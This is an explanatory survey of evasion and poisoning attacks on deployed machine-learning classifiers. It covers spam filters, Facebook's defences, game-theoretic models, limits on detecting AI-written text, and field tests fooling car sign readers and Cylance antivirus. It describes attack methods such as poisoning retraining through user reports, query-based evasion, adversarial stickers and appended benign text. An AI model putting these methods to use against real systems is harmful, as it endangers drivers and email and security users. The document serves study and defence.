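# Evasion and Poisoning of Deployed Machine Learning Systems: Who Wins in the Field

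## Evasion, poisoning and what winning would mean

A recognition system is software that uses a trained model to sort inputs, such as spam from wanted mail, malware from harmless programs, or a live face from a photograph held up to the camera. Email providers, antivirus companies, banks and social networks depend on such systems, and some of the inputs come from people who profit when the sorting goes wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the study of their attacks and the defences against them. Early work, in 2004, concerned spam filters. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when researchers showed that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts more than 11,000 papers in the field from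 2021 to July 2024.

Researchers disagree about how much of this work describes what happens to deployed systems, meaning those with real users or customers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academics and industry engineers, reviewed all 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% of them included experiments on real systems. This section covers what happens to deployed systems that sort inputs, not attempts to make chat assistants break their rules.

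### Two attacks on one spam filter

A simple spam filter can judge mail by its words, though modern filters do much more. In this example, which uses invented figures, the operator supplies 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 wanted ones, and the software counts how many messages in each group contain each word. "Refinance" occurs in 200 of the spam messages and 10 of the wanted ones, so it is 20 times as common in spam and scores 20. "Guaranteed" occurs in 100 spam messages and 10 wanted ones, so it scores 10. "Meeting" occurs in 10 and 200, so it scores 1/20, and "agenda" occurs in 10 and 100, so it scores 1/10. The filter multiplies the scores of the words in each new message and blocks the message if the result is above 10.

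Such a filter makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. Blocking a genuine bank letter about a guaranteed refinance rate is a false positive, a harmless input flagged as harmful. Spam that gets through is a false negative. Raising the threshold above 10 reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained system misjudges it, without changing the system itself. An offer of "guaranteed refinance" scores 20 × 10 = 200, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", the product falls to 1 and the filter lets the message through.

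Poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback from which a system learns. Suppose the operator keeps retraining the filter on newer mail, using users' spam reports. The spammer sends 1,000 messages that all contain "meeting" and "agenda", and users report every one. The two words now occur in 1,010 of 2,000 spam messages and score about 2.5 and 5. An honest email about a meeting agenda used to score 1/200 but now scores almost 13, so the filter blocks it, although nobody has mislabelled anything. Vassilev and colleagues describe this kind of attack, which researchers first demonstrated on spam filters in 2008. It is meant to cause so many false positives that the filter becomes unusable. Poisoning can also let spam through, for instance if the attacker controls accounts whose false reports of "not spam" enter the training data.

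In the taxonomy, evasion belongs to the deployment stage and poisoning to the training stage. These stages are less distinct for a filter that learns continuously, because a message it classifies today may become training data tomorrow.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it. A spammer who could read the filter's word scores, for example, could calculate the smallest set of additions that would get a message through. The altered message would be an adversarial example, an input changed (usually by calculation) to make a model err. Most spammers lack this knowledge and have to make black-box attacks. They can send trial inputs, called queries, and watch the response, or they can try a transfer attack, in which they prepare the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. According to Vassilev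 and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

### A model inside a system

A thousand queries is a small number for an attack on a bare model, but it may be far too many for an attack on a product whose operator limits and monitors attempts. The model is the trained component, and the system is everything around it, including rules, reputation data, rate limits and human review.

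Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe Facebook's defence against spam as a funnel of four layers. The first checks whether a script or bot is performing the action, which rules out rapid repeated queries. The second checks whether the user legitimately obtained the account or permission behind the action. The third compares the account's activity, such as its speed and its pattern of contacts, with that of normal users. In the last layer, a model examines the content of the post, and this model is the component that researchers usually attack in their papers. A separate step then picks the response, which may be a ban, a removal, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from bots) or simply waiting. A blocked attacker typically cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may draw different responses on different occasions.

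If each of four layers missed 10% of attacks, and their failures were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would pass them all. But independence is a strong assumption. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) drew on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The vulnerabilities it found were often in the programmed logic that combined the outputs of several models, and when one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models had to work on data they could not handle. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines a similar weakness using Magika, a file-type classifier whose developers never presented it as robust against attack. When a malware scanner relies on such a model, fooling the model may be enough to defeat the scanner. Extra components therefore help the defender when an attacker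 must get past all of them, but can hurt when the rest of the system relies on a single one.

Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew the software and the models thoroughly. Systems that cut off a user after several suspicious inputs therefore have an advantage, but only a small one if the attacker can easily return under another identity.

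Attackers evade a system in order to get something else. A spammer wants a sale or a password, so a person has to open the message, believe it and act on it. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), an influential essay, argued for filters that learn from content because spammers might get round any other barrier, but "they have to deliver their message". A text so disguised that no software recognises it may also fail to sell anything. But the spammer is free to rewrite the whole message, whereas much laboratory work allows only tiny changes to an input. Evtimov and colleagues observe that most relevant adversaries cannot make such tiny changes and have no reason to limit themselves to them. A laboratory success rate can therefore overstate or understate how well an attack would work in the field.

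### The cycle of adaptation

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011), written when Facebook's defences were making 25 billion checks a day, describes the contest between attacker and defender as a cycle of four phases. In Attack, a new campaign runs unnoticed. In Detect, the operator has noticed it but is still preparing a response, which means staff or software must gather examples, label them, train a model and load it onto the servers. In Defense, the response works. In Mutate, the attacker has realised this and is looking for a variant that gets through, after which the cycle starts again.

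Their example began with phishing messages, which lure people into giving up their passwords. The messages had predictable subject lines, and Facebook filtered on the text. The attackers broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images, and varied the channels they used. Facebook then added users' spam reports and senders' network addresses to its models, which forced the attackers to work through botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies around the world. That ended the attack, though similar ones kept coming.

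Delay occurs at every step and harms the side that is waiting. In one phishing campaign that Stein and colleagues plotted hour by hour, the system detected the attack only in hour 8. Until then, the attacker used each stolen account to send more messages and steal more accounts, so the damage came faster over time. The attacker also needs time to discover that messages no longer arrive, and then to find a change they can afford. Facebook's engineers deliberately lengthened both delays. They hid a suspected phishing account's messages from the intended victims but left them visible to the account itself, and their models gave more weight to features that are expensive to change, such as network addresses, than to wording, which costs almost nothing to change.

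Retraining fixes the weakness that the last attack exposed but gives no assurance about the next one, and Evtimov and colleagues compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole. Retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data. A defender who retrains quickly on users' reports shortens the Detect phase but has less time to check the reports, and Stein and colleagues mention attackers who tried to manipulate them. In response, Facebook limited how often people could report and weighted each report by the reporter's reputation.

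### Five measures of who is ahead

An observer who wants to know who is winning this contest has to decide what to count. There are at least five candidates:

- Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The goal needs stating, because fooling the model, reaching the inbox and obtaining a password will give three very different rates for the same campaign.
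- Volume of harm reaching users is the number of spam messages delivered, accounts stolen or dollars lost. It depends on the number of attempts as much as on the success rate.
- Cost to the attacker includes accounts, network addresses, software, labour and the risk of arrest. Researchers often count queries instead, which, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, leaves out time and expertise. Security engineers have long aimed to make attacks cost more than they bring in, a condition that theorists have stated formally.
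- Cost to honest users covers false positives, extra checks and waiting. Some defences raise it directly: training a model on adversarial examples with correct labels makes it harder to fool but, according to Vassilev and colleagues, usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Time to recover is how long a new attack keeps harm above its earlier level.

These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages a week and 20,000 of them (2%) arrive. The provider retrains its filter and the share falls to 1%, but the spammer responds by sending five million, so 50,000 arrive. The attack success rate has halved and, at a constant price per message sent, each delivered message costs the spammer twice as much. The provider can truthfully report a better filter, even though users now receive two and a half times as much spam.

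Stein and colleagues faced this kind of choice, between flagging fewer honest users by mistake and responding sooner. They would rather deploy a filter with a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than wait until tomorrow for one with a 1% rate, when the same attack affects 100,000. The earlier filter has twice the false-positive rate but does far better on attack volume and recovery time.

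Whether defenders are winning also depends on whose users are counted. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says disruption displaces threats and raises their cost but rarely ends them. Its examples include scam operations that surfaced in new countries after sustained enforcement, and spyware vendors that returned under new names after sanctions or lawsuits. These are whole criminal businesses, unlike a spammer testing subject lines, but the same reasoning applies to filters, since a fall in harm on one platform can coincide with a rise on another.

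### Kinds of evidence, and what goes unseen

No single kind of evidence covers all five measures. Theory can show what follows from assumptions about costs and information, but not whether those assumptions hold. When researchers break a product, they prove that a weakness existed on the day of the test, but not that criminals use it. Official tests allow fair comparison by running the same attacks against several products, but only for the attacks the testers included. Operators' records cover enormous numbers of real attacks, but the operators have an interest in the result. Measurements by outsiders avoid that interest but cover less. Underground prices provide direct evidence about attackers' costs, criminal cases detail the motives and methods of the people police caught, and surveys record what practitioners worry about.

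All of this evidence has a selection problem, because a successful evasion that nobody notices leaves no record. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state workforce agencies, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. We can't calculate a success rate from that number because it leaves out anyone who got through undetected. It could also rise because detection had improved. Meta acknowledges a similar limit in its monitoring of cyber misuse on its AI assistant, where its observations are "shaped by where and how we look".

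Vendors' choices about what to publish also filter the evidence. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on reporting flaws, notes that technical vulnerabilities may stay out of public view because vendors fix them quietly, and that the main public database of AI incidents leans towards newsworthy cases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compare 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds with the US securities filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk, before or after the incident. For system failures, the category that includes attacks, filings covered the risk type in 67% of incidents. But a general warning that attacks may happen does not describe an actual attack, and the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents. The study also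 included only incidents that had already become public.

The same difficulty affects the best-known claim about the field, that real attackers hardly ever use the calculated attacks of the research literature. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports "very few" known cases of harm to a production system from gradient-based attacks, which calculate how each change to an input would shift the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers have methods that take less effort, which may well be true. But they also concede that it is extremely difficult to prove whether an evasive input came from calculation or an educated guess, so some calculated attacks could have been recorded as something else.

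Operators are better placed than anyone else to correct for what they miss. They can have people label a random sample of the inputs their system let through, or exempt a small share of traffic from blocking to see what happens. Facebook's 2011 system included holdouts, which were cases set apart for evaluating its classifiers. Operators decide whether outsiders see such results.

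## What theory predicts about repeated attack and defence

The spammer in the invented example got past the filter by adding "meeting" and "agenda", which had no drawback for him. Most real disguises do have drawbacks, because extra words weaken a sales pitch and new accounts or network addresses cost money. Theorists have used these drawbacks to model attack and defence as a game, in which each side picks its best move given what it expects from the other. Their results don't show who is ahead at any particular company, but they do show which quantities decide it. The theorists also state their assumptions clearly enough for us to compare them with practice.

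### A game in which changes cost money

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) sets out an early formal model of a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier loses utility when it measures an input's features, such as its words, and when it makes a mistake. The adversary loses utility when it changes features and gains utility when a harmful input gets through. For each input that the classifier would block, the adversary finds the changes that would get it through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

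A defender can work out the same disguises. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that checks whether an incoming message could be either spam in its original form or the easiest disguise for a different spam message. The filter therefore treats a message as suspect if it only just looks innocent because of a few words that a spammer would choose to add.

They tested the idea on 2,893 messages sent to a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost 1 for each word added, so adding more than about 20 words to a message wasn't worthwhile. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were undisguised and all 481 when the spammer disguised them. The filter that expected disguises missed 93. It blocked no genuine mail, while the ordinary filter blocked two genuine messages. In a harder version, where the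 spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the filter that expected disguises missed 164.

The improvement is large, but the defender in this experiment had an unusual amount of information. The filter's designers knew what each change cost the spammer and what each delivered message earned. The spammer knew the filter's word scores but did not know that the designers had built it to account for disguised messages. Dalvi and colleagues concede that real opponents are unlikely to know each other's costs. They think rough guesses are plausible but left the effect of wrong guesses to later work.

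When the simulated game ran for many rounds, with the spammer and the filter both adapting each time, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. In one round the spammer added the most innocent-looking words, and the retrained filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped them, so the next version of the filter saw them only in genuine mail and again treated them as signs of it, which made them useful to the spammer once more. The cycle repeated because the filter was trained only on the latest round. An operator who keeps older examples in the training data might avoid this particular cycle.

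### When an attack pays

The adversary in this model knows whether a disguise will work. Real attackers often know only roughly how many of their attempts get through, and for them the rule becomes a condition on averages. An attack pays while

pass rate × gain per success > cost per attempt.

An attacker's break-even pass rate is the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success. Suppose each attempt costs 1 cent and each success brings in $2. The attacker then breaks even at a pass rate of 0.5%. A filter that passes 0.4% of attempts deters this attacker, who would spend 1 cent per attempt and earn 0.8 cents. If the cost falls to 0.5 cents, the break-even rate falls to 0.25%, and the same filter leaves a profit of 0.3 cents per attempt.

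An attack can become worthwhile without any change in the filter. Its volume may then jump, because an attacker who profits from one attempt will want to make a million attempts. An operator who tracked only the pass rate would not see why. Doubling the cost of an attempt deters attackers as much as halving the pass rate, which is one reason to make accounts or addresses harder to obtain instead of continuing to tune the model.

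Predicting whether a filter will deter attackers requires estimates of their costs and gains, which vary. A filter that deters one attacker may not deter another who has cheaper labour or richer victims. Underground markets reveal some of the costs, but not the value of an attacker's own time, and some attackers don't want money. Attackers also have to make attempts to discover the pass rate, so even a filter that deters them in the long run will receive some attacks from those who haven't yet learned it.

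### The price of finding a way through

Attackers must also put effort into finding a disguise that works before the campaign begins. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker already knows the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send as many queries as needed. The attacker's goal is to find a message that gets through and stays close to the one the spammer wants to send.

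Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and block the input if the total exceeds a threshold. (The invented filter that multiplied word scores belongs to this family, since multiplying scores amounts to adding their logarithms.) They proved that the number of queries an attacker needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. When features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter. When each feature is a word that is present or absent, and every change counts equally, the attacker can find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter exactly in either case.

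Polynomial growth can still mean many queries. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled, and simulated attacks on them. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on the list of words the attacker could use. The worst case took almost 6.5 million. Disguising a message took a median of 10 to 34 changed words, and more than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number. But in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker never found a starting point, and the query figures exclude those runs.

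Real attackers may need fewer queries than these counts. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they say that knowledge of the subject would cut the number considerably. Vassilev and colleagues give a far lower figure for recent black-box methods, which also suggests that fewer queries can be enough, although those methods are used against other kinds of model and for other goals. An attacker who would accept any evasion also needs fewer queries than one who wants the evasion that changes the original attack least.

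The assumption that attackers get free, unlimited and truthful answers is the one that fails most clearly in use. If an operator suspended each test account after 100 suspicious messages, 9,000 queries would use up 90 accounts. The answers may also be unreliable, as with Facebook's layered defence, and Lowd and Meek left open how well their results hold against such noisy classifiers.

They also assumed that the filter stays the same while the attacker studies it, and asked whether knowledge of the current filter would still be useful after frequent retraining. If the invented attacker who makes 0.3 cents per attempt spent $300 finding the disguise, the campaign would have to send 100,000 messages to recover that cost. If retraining makes the disguise useless after 50,000, the attacker has lost $150, even though the messages sent before then were profitable on average. Retraining can therefore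 deter an attacker even if it never produces a filter that is hard to evade, provided that the old disguise stops working soon enough and the next one costs about as much to find.

### Who moves first

An operator has to put a filter into service before anyone can test messages against it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this order as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding. The leader chooses the filter's weights, and the follower then changes future mail in whatever way serves it best overall. The leader therefore calculates how the follower would respond to each possible set of weights and picks the set that does best after that response, rather than the set that works best on past mail.

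The two sides' interests conflict but are not exact opposites. A spammer wants mail delivered and gains nothing from harming the provider in other ways. Brückner and Scheffer compared filters based on several versions of their game with ordinary filters on four email collections, training on a few hundred old messages and testing on later ones. On the three collections that spanned several years, the versions that assumed senders wanted delivery beat the ordinary filters. On the fourth, which covered only a few months, they offered little advantage. A version that assumed the sender wanted to do the provider as much damage as possible usually did worse than those built around delivery, which shows that planning for the worst imaginable opponent can produce a poorer filter than planning for a realistic one.

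The order of moves mattered less than one might expect. Over all the test periods, the best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than a filter designed for simultaneous moves 16 times and significantly worse 14 times. The advantage over ordinary filters also shrank as the amount of training mail grew, and a large provider has far more than a few hundred messages. The test mail was also archived, and its senders had never faced these filters. The results therefore show that anticipating change helps a filter stay accurate over time, but not that the filter would remain effective against a spammer who was studying it.

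Poisoning changes the order of moves, because the attacker acts before the defender trains the model. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes both orders in one framework and traces the difficulty to the usual assumption that future data will resemble the training data. Evasion breaks that assumption by changing the data the model sees after training, and poisoning breaks it by changing the training data itself. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed clean training data, but if a filter learns from incoming mail, a spammer can send it harmless messages containing the vocabulary of a later campaign. The filter then learns to trust those words before the campaign starts. The damage depends on how much of the training data the attacker controls. If the attacker controls all of it, Barreno and colleagues find it difficult to see how the system could learn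 anything useful.

### A ceiling on detection

So far the attacker's inputs have differed from genuine ones, and the defender's problem has been to keep up with the differences. If an attacker could imitate genuine inputs closely enough, there would be little left to detect. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, put a number on this for text written by language models. Their bound uses two quantities:

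- Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources are. Take any set of possible texts and compare the probability that each source produces a text from that set. TV is the largest gap that any set can give. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never overlap.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks texts. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

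The bound is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The formula holds because the share of machine text that any detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector may flag only 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Averaging the maximum share over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula. For TV = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models improve, which would push the ceiling towards 0.5.

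The mathematics isn't specific to text, so the bound also covers spam, malware and faces. But attackers in those areas usually have a purpose that limits how closely they can imitate genuine examples. Spam has to contain an offer, so it can't match ordinary mail in every respect. A machine-written essay can match an ordinary essay and still serve its user, so the bound is a more serious problem for text detectors than for spam filters.

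Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reply that a detector can judge many texts together. For example, someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can look at all its posts. The bound then depends on the total variation distance between whole collections of posts, which rises towards 1 as the collections grow, provided the two sources differ at all.

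Suppose, for example, that 60% of a bot's posts and 40% of a person's contain a certain phrase, and that the posts are otherwise indistinguishable. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is then 0.2, and a detector that judges a single post by this phrase is wrong 40% of the time. If the detector instead checks whether the phrase occurs in more than half of 101 independent posts from one account, it is wrong only about 2% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the required number of samples grows with 1/TV², so a detector needs about four times as many posts if TV is halved.

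This works only if the detector has many samples, which a teacher with a single essay does not, and knows that they share a source. The simplest version also requires the samples to be independent, although Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to some dependent samples. An attacker can undermine the shared-source requirement by using a new account for every few posts, and a person who edits some of a bot's posts makes the account a mixture of both sources. Using many accounts costs money, however, so the outcome still depends partly on the attacker's cost per attempt.

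### Does retraining make an attacker's knowledge stale?

Researchers have run some direct tests of Lowd and Meek's question about retraining, using network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for signs of an attack and alert an organisation's staff. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) built three detectors and retrained them daily on public traffic data. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples but did include a sample from earlier days, to stop the models from forgetting older patterns.

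The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the model on one day and used it to calculate changes to the traffic data. An attack on the same day reduced accuracy from over 99% to between 15% and 84%, depending on the model and the method. When the attacker used the same knowledge a day later, after the model had been retrained once, accuracy was at least 93% in every case.

Accuracy is not the best measure here, because elShehaby and Matrawy altered the harmless traffic as well as the malicious traffic, which a real intruder would have no reason to do. The share of malicious traffic caught says more about evasion. For one of the three attack methods, it changed as follows:

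| Detector | Before the attack | Same-day knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Support vector machine (a linear model) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining fully restored the linear model. The simple neural network had missed almost no malicious traffic before the attack, but it still missed 10% to 14% in the two days after retraining. An attacker who breaks even when 0.5% of attempts succeed, as in the invented example, would keep attacking.

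The experiment lasted three days, used detectors built for the purpose, and assumed the attacker would be delayed. An attacker who could study each new model as soon as it appeared would get the same-day results every day. elShehaby and Matrawy think this unlikely, because intrusion detectors report to an organisation's own staff and give outsiders no answers to learn from. But for the same reason, an attacker is unlikely to have full knowledge of the model at all. The two researchers also expect retraining to make little difference against attackers who know nothing about the model and make random changes to their traffic, because these attackers have no knowledge that could become outdated. Such changes work inconsistently and can make an attack easier to detect.

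elShehaby and Matrawy's follow-up, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), studied model design rather than retraining. It tested about 2,200 configurations against an attacker with full knowledge. A network with one hidden layer and 30 input features kept the attack success rate below 30% under the strongest attack in the comparison. The rate was above 50% for deeper networks with all 123 features, even after training on adversarial examples. Part of the small network's advantage came from gradient masking, where the attacker's calculation gets too little signal to find a good change. The network may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who searches in another way, such as with a transfer attack.

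## Researchers' attacks on products in use

Commercial products are harder to study than the filters and intrusion detectors researchers build for their own experiments, because outsiders usually can't inspect the model and may not know what other checks surround it. Researchers have still attacked cars, antivirus software, a web browser and Gmail, and in several cases we know how the vendor responded.

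Researchers can measure how often the attacks they try succeed, and they can retest to see whether a repair works. But their tests can't show how often criminals attempt the same attacks. Researchers don't need an attack to make money, and they can spend longer on it than a criminal would find worthwhile. One project described here took 18 months.

### Hiding road signs from cars

Many new cars use a camera and a trained model to read traffic signs, which they show on the dashboard. Since 2017, researchers have published several methods for making printed stickers that hide a sign from such a model, but they tested these methods almost entirely on models built for research. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three of the methods on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They didn't know how the cars'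 models worked, so they used transfer attacks, in which the stickers are calculated on other models, in this case research models. In the original papers, transfer attacks with the three methods had succeeded 51.6% of the time on average.

On the roof of an empty parking structure, the team drove each car at 5 mph past a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognised both signs and the other three recognised one each, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The team tried all three methods on each pairing, with each method prepared on two research models. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to see it.

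Without stickers, the cars displayed the signs every time. With stickers, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs, so the overall attack success rate was 6.67%.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still read speed limits correctly. The rates in the original papers were a poor guide to what would work. One of the two successful signs used RP2, which had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed on every car, although its inventors had reported a success on an unnamed commercial vehicle. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three methods because nobody had published the code, but mistakes in rebuilding them are unlikely to explain the failures, since the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on research models.

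Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. One that succeeded a third of the time would fail three times in a row in about 30% of cases. But since none of the 28 combinations ever succeeded, it is very unlikely that many of them were this effective. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, including one they named only to disguise which four they had tested.

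The 6.67% is an average over cars, and the odds would be different for an attacker targeting only one model. Two of the six altered stop signs fooled the vulnerable car every time, so an attacker who owned that model could find a working sign by trying all six, but still couldn't control which cars drove past it afterwards.

### Why it matters that cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues propose that the attacks failed so often partly because cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars treated the sign as present until they had passed that place. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, typically retains a detection for less than three seconds.

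To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise recognise the sign. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and the outcomes are independent. If a sticker hides the real sign with probability 0.9 at each moment, it stays hidden throughout with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If a printed image makes a false sign appear with probability 0.1 at each moment, the car displays the false sign with probability

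1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Averaging over the moments would give success rates of 90% for hiding and 10% for the false sign, but the false sign is the more likely problem for the driver.

The moments are not independent, since a sticker that fools a camera from 20 metres will probably fool it from 19 metres too. If an attack always either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, the rates would go back to 90% and 10%. Real attacks probably fall between that case and full independence.

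Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to reassess the published methods. They divided a car's approach into stretches just long enough for it to recognise and store a sign, and multiplied the hiding rates for all the stretches. The following table shows the results for attacks made with full knowledge of a research model:

| Method | Average hiding rate over all distances | Estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach |
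| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 did badly because its effect was uneven. It hid the sign in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, where the car would get a second chance to see it. SIB's version for creating false signs had looked weaker than its hiding version when judged by averages, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 87.6%. For transfer attacks between research models, the average hiding rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6% once the calculation included memory, which is much closer to the 6.67% on real cars.

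Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without sign memory resisted every attack tried on it, and the one car on which two attacks succeeded had sign memory. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential factor, and they couldn't inspect the manufacturers' models to look for others.

The slow test speed may also have favoured the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign, and a sticker has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the sticker succeeds about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 73% at 35 mph. The two stickers that worked at 5 mph passed a demanding test, and some that failed might do better at normal road speeds.

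If memory makes it easier to create false signs than to hide real ones, attacks with false signs should work well on commercial cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, using computer-generated images that resembled logos or street art. Only 21% of the people they surveyed thought the images showed a real sign. The team drove two commercial cars past the images ten times in each of several arrangements, and made sure that the cars had forgotten the previous run. A false speed limit or "children crossing" sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

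This fits the memory argument but doesn't isolate memory's effect, because Ma and colleagues also used a newer attack and mostly different signs. It also doesn't show that the cars would have braked, since the researchers only watched the displays. They tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Images made with three older methods never made it stop. In the case the team examined most closely, the car recognised the image too late to react.

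Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers of all four cars and agreed not to reveal which car was which. They don't describe any fixes. Ma and colleagues also concealed the brands they tested. Withholding these details protects drivers from copycat attacks, but it also keeps buyers from finding out whether their own car was vulnerable or whether the manufacturer has fixed it.

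### An older camera and its replacement

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020; ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems) describes a well-known earlier test by the security company McAfee, which spent 18 months working on a camera made by Mobileye, a supplier to many carmakers. The researchers began with stickers designed to fool their own classifier. The stickers also worked on the camera in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, so the researchers tried using fewer. Eventually, a single piece of black tape about two inches long made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

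The tape supports Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers often have easier options than calculation. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Mobileye disputed that the camera had been unusually easy to fool, saying that a person could have misread the sign too. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't realise that anyone had altered it.

The driver had to activate the cruise control after the camera had misread the sign. The car then began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The researchers told The Register (2020) that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake, and that features such as collision avoidance might also help. The camera was in more than 40 million vehicles, but this figure is a poor guide to how many could have sped up by themselves, because the acceleration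 depended on an early version of a Tesla feature. McAfee described the work as "highly academic at this time".

McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in September and October 2019. Neither announced plans to fix the existing equipment, but Mobileye said newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem. McAfee tried one 2020 vehicle with the latest version and could not fool the camera, but stressed that this testing was very limited. Fortune (2020) reported that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and McAfee said Tesla's newest cars did not appear to read traffic signs at all.

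The improved camera protected people who bought new cars, but cars with the old one stayed on the road. An email provider can replace its filter for all users at once, but if a repair comes only with new hardware, recovery time depends on how long people keep their cars.

### The Cylance bypass

Traditional antivirus software recognises malware by signatures, patterns taken from known malicious files. Cylance, a subsidiary of BlackBerry, sold CylancePROTECT, which instead used a trained model to score files. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed that malware could get past CylancePROTECT if it contained harmless text from a video game. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reported that the product missed almost 90% of the 384 malicious programs that Skylight altered this way, and all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019.

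The trick resembles the spammer's use of "meeting" and "agenda" in the invented example, but it is easier on the attacker, because a malicious program can carry unused text and still do the same damage. Once somebody has found text that works as a disguise, adding it takes almost no effort.

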